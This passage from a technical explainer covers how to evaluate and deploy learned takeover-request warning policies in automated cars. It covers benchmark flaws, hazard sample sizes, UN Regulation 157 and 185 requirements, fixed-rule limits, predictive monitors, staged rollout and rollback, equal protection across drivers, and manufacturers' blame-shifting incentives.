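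The DAUS formula penalises false alarms only weakly. If VLAlert alerted at every second of every video, M would stay at 0.503, V would rise to 1, and P would fall only to about 0.12, the share of seconds labelled "alert". U would be close to 1 because the first alert would come at the start of each video. DAUS would then be about 0.49, the same as for the real system. When the researchers chose thresholds, they also constrained the share of dangerous videos with an alert, but that doesn't discourage constant alarms, because a system that always alerts covers every dangerous video.

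The difference of 0.0126 between VLAlert and Open-BADAS is hard to interpret for other reasons. Based on a calculation from the published figures, nearly all of it comes from VLAlert's longer lead time, as VLAlert's precision was only slightly higher. The researchers also tuned VLAlert's decision rules to maximise DAUS on the same videos they used for the comparison, but they tuned the Open-BADAS threshold for balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of alert and non-alert seconds classified correctly.

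The version of Open-BADAS they trained was probably also weaker than the original, because they kept its video encoder fixed and trained only the part that turns the encoder's output into a prediction. When Goldshmidt and colleagues trained the encoder too, average precision on their own data rose from 0.707 to 0.928. VLAlert may still be the better system, but this comparison doesn't establish that.

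VLAlert's benchmark includes three older datasets. Goldshmidt and colleagues report that between 40 and 92 per cent of the accidents they checked in these datasets didn't involve the car with the camera. The published labelling rules don't distinguish these accidents from ones that did, so a system trained on these labels may learn to warn its driver about a collision two lanes away.

### Alerts before 221 takeovers

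Wang and colleagues also tested VLAlert on takeovers in cars with Level 2 assistance. They started with 285 clips and removed those in which the driver seemed to have taken over for comfort or another reason unrelated to danger. In the remaining 221, VLAlert gave an alert in the 5 seconds before the takeover in 88.7 per cent of cases, compared with 74.2 per cent for Open-BADAS. VLAlert's average lead time in those cases was 3.88 seconds.

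The researchers didn't retune either system for these clips, which makes the result more convincing than the main comparison. But every clip contains a takeover, so the test can't measure false alarms, and neither can the 200 collisions in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*. A program that flagged 41 per cent of seconds at random would flag at least one of the last five seconds in 93 per cent of clips, and two in a row in 45 per cent. VLAlert's 88.7 per cent is impressive only if the system is usually silent in ordinary driving, which these clips can't show.

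### What recordings cannot show

Drivers often take over for reasons other than a hazard. Of the 16,446 takeovers in Wang and Zhou's dataset, about 60 per cent were for turns, lane changes, or stops at traffic lights and signs. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research that sorted 739 takeovers by Cadillac and Tesla drivers into four groups. Only one group consisted of evasive manoeuvres, and in another the drivers accelerated. A warning system trained to predict all takeovers would learn to send a request whenever the driver was about to turn onto another road.

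Removing such cases requires judgement. When Wang and Zhou had 325 clips labelled a second time, 79 per cent of the new labels matched the old ones. If a fifth of the labels are doubtful and a system agrees with 80 per cent of them, a tester can't tell whether the disagreements come from errors in the system or in the labels.

The absence of a takeover is equally ambiguous. A driver may have missed a real danger and avoided a crash by luck. The test would count a warning then as a false alarm, although the driver might have welcomed it. Some warnings that the test counts as justified may also have been unnecessary, since the car might have coped without the driver.

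The most important limit is that the driver never heard the warning. If a system would have sent a request 8 seconds before the driver braked, the recording can't show whether he would have looked up, ignored it or swerved. It therefore provides no estimate of h₁, the probability of a crash despite a warning, and no evidence about alarm fatigue. The rest of the recording after the first warning is also an unreliable test of the policy, because a driver who heard the warning might have slowed down and never reached the situation that follows.

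Detecting every hazard 4 seconds ahead might give the Level 2 drivers in these recordings enough time to take over, but not someone reading a book in a Level 3 car. Recordings are best used to measure false alarms and detection under real conditions, because measuring a warning's effect requires a driver who can hear it.

### How many hazards a test needs

Suppose a system detects all 300 hazards in a test. Its true miss rate may still be above zero. If the system missed a share m of hazards, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent hazards would be

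(1 − m)ⁿ

If m is 1 per cent and n is 300, this probability is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. A system with a miss rate of 1 per cent or more would therefore get through the test with no misses less than 5 per cent of the time, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. The limit is roughly 3/n.

At one hazard per 100 hours, finding 300 hazards takes 30,000 hours of driving, or 3.2 million kilometres at 108 km/h. All 205 hours of BATON would contain about two hazards. If the system missed one hazard, the same claim would need about 474 hazards and more than 47,000 hours of driving. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent, the system would have to detect 3,000 hazards without a miss, which would take 300,000 hours.

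False alarms are much easier to measure than missed crashes. If a system gives one false alarm per hour, 100 hours of varied driving will produce about 100 of them, enough to put the true rate between roughly 0.8 and 1.2 per hour. A short test can therefore rule out a system that warns too often, but it can't show that a system that rarely warns is safe.

A tester can reduce the work by saving only the parts of a drive that contain hazards and measuring false alarms separately on ordinary driving. But if only hard braking or a takeover triggers the recording, the collection will leave out hazards that the driver never noticed and that ended harmlessly by luck. These include some of the cases where a warning would have been most useful.

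The 300 hazards also have to be varied and new to the system. If 200 of them are the same roadworks on different days, the test gives little evidence about how the system handles fallen loads or fog. If a designer studies the misses, adjusts the threshold and runs the same test again, the system may well get a perfect score, but the 3/n limit no longer applies, because the designer has fitted the system to those hazards.

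## Putting a learned warning policy on the road

Even a learned policy that does well on recordings can decide only some of a car's warnings on the road, because the law fixes the others. UN Regulation No. 157, the United Nations rules for cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways, makes many takeover requests compulsory.

### What Regulation 157 fixes

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and lists the situations that require one.

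| Situation | When the request must start |
|---|---|
| Planned event, such as a motorway exit | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond |
| Unplanned event, such as road construction | On detection |
| Failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation | Immediately on detection |
| Driver out of the seat | After more than 1 second |
| Seat belt unbuckled | When the belt opens |
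| Driver seems unavailable | After at most 15 seconds of a separate warning |
| Driver uses a pedal or the indicator | At once, unless the input is slight enough to be accidental |

The car treats a driver as available to take over if, in the last 30 seconds, it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and a conscious head movement. Someone reading a book can easily pass that test, so it doesn't replace an estimate of attention.

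A takeover request starts with a visual signal plus a sound or vibration, and the car suspends any film or game on its own displays. Within 4 seconds the request must become stronger and include a vibration or other signal the driver can feel. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts its minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may start immediately. The car switches on its hazard lights, aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s², and stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane.

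These times determine how early the car must request a takeover for a planned event. A car that holds 30 metres a second for 10 seconds covers 300 metres, and braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes another 113 metres. It must send the request at least 413 metres before the motorway exit, unless it slows down while it waits for the driver.

For roadworks, much depends on whether detection means passing the sign at 600 metres or getting the camera report at 210 metres. The camera report raises the probability of a blocked lane to 0.79. The main thing left for a learned policy to set is how much evidence is enough. The manufacturer would have to defend that choice, because it must declare which types of situation trigger a request.

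The regulation also prevents the car from withdrawing a request, which ends only when the driver switches the system off, for example by taking over, or when the minimal risk manoeuvre starts. If the roadworks turn out to be on the shoulder and the driver ignores the request, the car will stop on the motorway unnecessarily.

### Newer rules, and finding out which cars are on sale

Regulation 157 has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*. The times above come from the version that took effect in January 2023. The United Nations received further proposals in 2025 to amend the regulation, so a designer should check the times against the current text.

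On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted broader rules that also cover fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect roughly a month later.

UN Regulation No. 185, one of the new instruments, relies more on a manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass/fail tests, according to UN meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. The standard is a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated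 Driving Systems* (2026), a legal summary of the draft. Manufacturers must also show that their virtual tests are credible. For a learned warning policy, that should include showing that the simulated drivers respond like real ones.

The new rules leave some questions about takeovers open. They distinguish types of automated feature, and one type, ADSF-1, may pass control to a "fallback user" in some situations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An April 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), recommended removing an explanation of how the fallback would differ between ADSF-1 and ADSF-2, because the drafting group had not fully explored the differences. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework.

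An approval doesn't establish that a Level 3 car is on sale, so availability has to be checked in each country against official lists and the manufacturer's current specification for the model. For Great Britain, the starting point is the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, which the agency updated on 22 May 2026. Advertising is less reliable, because a car that steers itself may still be Level 2. Separate UN rules, published by EUR-Lex, apply to Level 2 systems.

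### How a good fallback changes the decision

The earlier calculations used 0.9 for h₀, the probability that a hazard ends in a crash if the driver gets no warning. That is far too high for roadworks if the car meets Regulation 157, which requires it to be able to stop by itself behind a blocked lane. A car travelling at 30 metres a second needs to decelerate at only 2.1 m/s² if it starts braking 210 metres away. Even if it starts at 90 metres, it needs 5 m/s², and under the regulation only braking harder than that is an emergency manoeuvre.

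A warning therefore prevents fewer crashes. With C = 1,000, c = 1 and no risk from needless takeovers, if the fallback means that a warning lowers the crash probability by 0.1 instead of 0.7, the warning threshold rises from 1/700 to 1/100. Slow drivers also raised the threshold in an earlier example, but there 80 per cent of hazards ended in a crash despite a warning. With a good fallback it might be 5 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the threshold alone whether a car has slow drivers or a good fallback.

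Stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous. Calinescu and colleagues regard it as a last resort and give it a separate risk in their model. To see how this risk affects the threshold, suppose that without a warning the car always has to stop at a hazard, and that it hits something ahead in 5 per cent of cases. With a warning, 80 per cent of drivers take over, and 2.5 per cent of those crash. In the other 20 per cent of cases, the car has to stop as before. The table adds the chance that another vehicle hits the stopped car. All the numbers are invented.

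| Chance of being hit after stopping | h₀ | h₁ | Threshold if false alarms never cause a stop | Threshold if 2% of false alarms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1/20 | 1/20 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1/100 | 1/34 |
| 30% | 0.35 | 0.09 | 1/260 | 1/38 |

In the fourth column, a more dangerous stop makes a warning more valuable, so the agent should warn on weaker evidence. The last column includes drivers who ignore a false alarm until the car stops, which cancels most of this effect because the extra warnings cause some of the dangerous stops they are meant to prevent. The agent's state should include whether there is a usable shoulder and how much traffic is behind the car. The simulator should make the car stop after any unanswered warning, whether or not the hazard is real.

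### Limits the policy cannot override

A designer can protect drivers from a badly trained policy by leaving compulsory requests to fixed rules. The learned policy can then add requests but can't delay or suppress the compulsory ones:

send if a fixed rule requires it, or if the policy chooses to and the cap allows it

The fixed rules need a definition of detection, such as a probability of 0.5 that the lane is blocked. In the roadworks example, a camera report of a blocked lane at 210 metres would then trigger the request whatever the policy had learned. The policy could warn earlier but could not wait for a better view. This protects against a policy that waits too long, but gives up some of the possible benefit of learning.

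The cap limits optional requests in each car, whereas the constraints used in training limit an average. With a cap of one every two hours, a fault that made the policy choose a request every minute would produce 1 optional request in that time instead of 120. But if the policy uses its one request on weak evidence, it can't make another optional request an hour later when there is a better reason. The designer should therefore include the remaining allowance in the state and train the agent with the cap in place. Compulsory requests must not count towards the cap.

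Neither limit helps when the fixed rules detect nothing and the policy fails to give a needed warning. In that case, the car needs a separate monitor that looks ahead and can send a takeover request or slow the car. If the monitor uses the same sensors and driver model as the policy, it may make the same mistakes.

### A controller built from a model of attention

Calinescu and colleagues' method, introduced earlier for its Pareto front, produces a controller small enough for a person to inspect. The controller is designed to keep drivers attentive, not to decide when to send takeover requests.

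The inputs come from eye-tracking glasses, a smartwatch that measures heart rate and sweating, and the car itself. DeepTake, the takeover predictor described earlier, estimates whether the driver would respond to a takeover request, how quickly, and how well they would then drive. The system combines these estimates with the car's speed to classify the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The researchers also plan to lower the driver's rating when the sensor data fall in a region where tests have not shown DeepTake's predictions to be robust.

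The controller is a table with 16 entries for when the driver isn't fully attentive. Each entry covers one combination of the driver's state, the alerts already on and the current speed, and selects one of eight combinations of alerts and speed. When the driver becomes attentive, the controller switches off the alerts and returns to normal speed. Otherwise a timer makes it choose again, so it can try a stronger alert.

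A program called a probabilistic model checker calculates the expected nuisance, risk and progress over a drive for any such table. These figures are guaranteed to be correct for the model, but they are averages, so they don't limit what can happen on one drive. For real drivers, they are only as accurate as the model's estimates of how drivers gain and lose attention.

The model also assumes that the chance of a change in attention depends only on the current state. If λ is the rate at which drivers in some state leave it, the chance of leaving within time t is

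1 − e^(−λt)

If attentive drivers lose attention after 10 minutes on average, their chance of losing it in the next minute is 9.5 per cent in the model, whether they have been attentive for one minute or an hour. The model also leaves out alarm fatigue, so the hundredth alert works as well as the first. A designer could add the number of recent alerts to the state, but this would require a larger table and more driver data.

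Calinescu and colleagues consider DeepTake accurate enough because the car can always fall back on a minimal risk manoeuvre. That is less reassuring because they treat the manoeuvre as risky in the same paper. DeepTake was 96 per cent accurate in predicting whether the driver would respond, but 83 per cent accurate in predicting the quality of the takeover. The results are calculated trade-offs, and a driving simulator study with people was still to come.

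### A monitor that predicts violations

*Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for checking predictions while a system is running. The paper applies it mainly to insulin delivery for diabetes, but also tests it on simulated driving.

In the driving case, a neural network takes in 3 seconds of data, including the car's speed, its controls and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and predicts the car's acceleration over the next 2 seconds. The program runs the network 30 times, randomly leaving out some connections each time, and uses the spread of the results to calculate a 95 per cent range for each future step. The monitor then checks these ranges against a written requirement that acceleration always stays between −6 and 6 m/s².

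The result is two margins, one for the worst case and one for the best. If the predicted range at some step is −7 to −4 m/s², the car breaks the lower limit of −6 m/s² by 1 m/s² in the worst case and stays 2 m/s² inside it in the best. The monitor then takes the lowest margin of each kind across all steps in the prediction.

Dong and colleagues prove that if the worst-case margin is positive, every value in the predicted ranges meets the requirement. The proof does not guarantee that the car will meet it, because the car's real acceleration may fall outside the ranges. If each of the 20 ranges contained the real acceleration 95 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all 20 would be right together only 36 per cent of the time.

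The researchers compared their monitor with one that checked only the average prediction. The drivers were cautious and aggressive programs following another car on a straight road.

| | Cautious driver | Aggressive driver |
|---|---|---|
| Average notice, average prediction only | 0.13 s | 0.45 s |
| Average notice, new monitor | 1.70 s | 1.50 s |
| F1 score, average prediction only | 0.15 | 0.41 |
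| F1 score, new monitor | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The new monitor scored well, but the alternative, which used only the average prediction, was weak. About 17 per cent of the cautious driver's data segments met the requirement. If the test data were similar, declaring every segment safe would have given an F1 score of about 0.30, twice that of the weaker monitor.

The researchers then used the monitor to adjust the throttle and brake. The average number of violations fell from 4.88 to 0.51 for the cautious driver and from 4.18 to 0.52 for the aggressive one. It is unclear how much of this drop came from prediction, because the new controller also limited the throttle and brake at all times, which alone would prevent some hard braking. The violations were harsh acceleration or braking, not crashes. The paper gives no collision counts, although a limit on braking could cause a collision in an emergency.

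To use this method for takeover requests, a designer would need a different requirement, for example that the time left always exceeds the takeover time plus 2 seconds to steer clear. With 7 seconds left and a predicted takeover time of 2.5 to 5.5 seconds, the margin runs from −0.5 to 2.5 seconds. A monitor that acts on the worst case would send the request because the margin could be negative. A less certain predictor would give a wider range and trigger more requests, so the monitor needs its own false-alarm test.

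### From silent running to wider release

A sensible first step is to run the learned policy silently. The existing rule sends every takeover request, while the car records what the learned policy would have done, including its decisions not to warn. If 10,000 cars each drive themselves for an hour a day and meet one hazard per 100 hours, the fleet meets 100 hazards a day. It would reach the 300 hazards from the earlier sample-size calculation in three days, but three days of similar weather would not provide enough variety. Engineers would also need to review random stretches of ordinary driving to find hazards that both the rule and the policy missed.

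Silent running, like replaying a recording, can't show how drivers would respond to the new timing or what would have happened if the car had warned them later than it did under the rule.

A supervised trial can show both. Participants read or watch films while a trained safety driver with a second set of controls watches the road. When both the rule and the policy would allow enough time, the car can select one at random, so that differences in response are not caused by the roads. The results should exclude the safety driver's reaction times.

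A limited release could begin in good weather on roads with a usable shoulder, with similar cars on the old rule for comparison. Suppose each car drives itself for an hour a day and gives one false alarm every two hours. Each driver would hear about 15 false alarms in 30 days. In the earlier model, where each false alarm multiplies the chance of a response by 0.995, that chance would still be 93 per cent. A successful first month can't rule out alarm fatigue, so the first group should use the system for longer before the manufacturer extends it to everyone.

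From then on, the manufacturer should track false alarms per hour, the slowest 5 per cent of responses, the share of requests that reach the stronger signal at 4 seconds, and the share that end with the car stopping itself. Drivers can't be allowed to switch off compulsory requests, but they may turn off optional pre-alerts or stop using the automation. If slow drivers stop using it, the figures can improve even though nobody has become faster. For example, if 80 drivers respond in 3 seconds and 20 in 6, the average is 3.6 seconds. If half of the slow drivers then stop using the system, the average falls to 3.3 seconds.

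Some of this monitoring is already required by law. Regulation 157 requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones to the approval authorities. An April 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would amend this rule to require the authorities to upload information about remedial action to a shared database within 14 days. Regulation 185 also requires manufacturers to monitor and report on vehicles in use, and GlobalAutoRegs describes draft guidance with thresholds for reporting critical occurrences. Manufacturers would still need their own measures of false alarms, because thousands of false alarms may never produce a critical incident.

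### What should trigger a rollback

Before release, while nobody has a reason to explain away bad results, the manufacturer should decide what would make it return to the old rule. It should return after a single case in which the software delayed or suppressed a compulsory request, or in which a serious crash followed a late or missing request that the old rule would have sent in time.

Other problems show up only as a change in a rate. Suppose drivers receive 1,000 takeover requests a week, and 1 per cent normally end with the car stopping itself, an average of 10 stops a week. If the manufacturer rolled back the policy after any week with 20 or more stops, it would do so needlessly about once in five or six years, assuming the stops are independent. If the true rate doubled, the count would reach 20 in about half of all weeks, so the manufacturer would probably notice within a fortnight.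 Similar triggers can cover false alarms, slow responses and drivers who stop using the automation. Crashes are too rare to serve as the only trigger.

A rollback is useful only if the old rule still works, so engineers must keep testing it with each new version of the sensors and software. Drivers also need to know about a rollback, since they may be used to the learned policy's timing.

The policy should not keep learning by trial and error in customers' cars, because these test results apply only to the version tested. Regulation 157 defines an identification number for software relevant to a car's approval, and a retrained warning policy would probably count as such software. Each new version should at least go through silent running again.

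### Personal thresholds and equal protection

Calinescu and colleagues propose building a personal controller from a driver's data and updating it as the driver changes. The clearest benefit for takeover requests is that a driver who needs 6 seconds to take over can get an earlier request than one who needs 3.

A personal threshold can have the opposite effect. In the earlier example, raising h₁ from 0.2 to 0.8 raised the threshold from 1/700 to 1/100. An agent that follows the formula would therefore give fewer warnings to a driver who is four times as likely to crash after a warning. This minimises the expected penalty, but it gives the least protection to people who may respond slowly because of age or poor hearing.

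The limit on crash probability suggested earlier would avoid this if it were the same for every driver and the car adapted to meet it. For a driver who responds slowly, the car might request a takeover earlier, use a stronger signal or drive more slowly. Some people would then have more false alarms or longer journeys, and they may reasonably complain that the car treats them worse. An average across all drivers can hide differences in protection, so a safety case should report results separately for slow and fast responders.

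### The incentive to hand over blame

Manufacturers want to avoid annoying their customers, but they have a reason to warn too often if they expect the driver to take the blame for crashes that follow a takeover request.

Suppose a manufacturer expects to be held responsible for every crash that happens without a takeover request, but for only a tenth of those that happen after one. For an early request with h₀ at 0.9 and h₁ at 0.2, this lowers the warning threshold slightly, from 1/700 to 1/880. For a late request with the same h₀ and h₁ at 0.8, the threshold falls from 1/100 to 1/820. The manufacturer's incentive to warn therefore increases more for late requests, which do less to prevent crashes. Together with the wish to avoid annoying customers, this could lead to a car that stays silent while the driver has plenty of time and then warns at the last moment.

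Regulation 157 partly limits this. The car has to keep driving after it sends a request, and taking hold of the wheel ends automated driving only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive. But a driver who is looking at the road counts as attentive, even if they don't yet understand the scene. The regulation also requires a data recorder that can be used to reconstruct the interactions between the system and the driver. Regulators could use those records to include in the system's results every crash within, say, 30 seconds of a request, whoever was steering, and to publish how much time each driver had.
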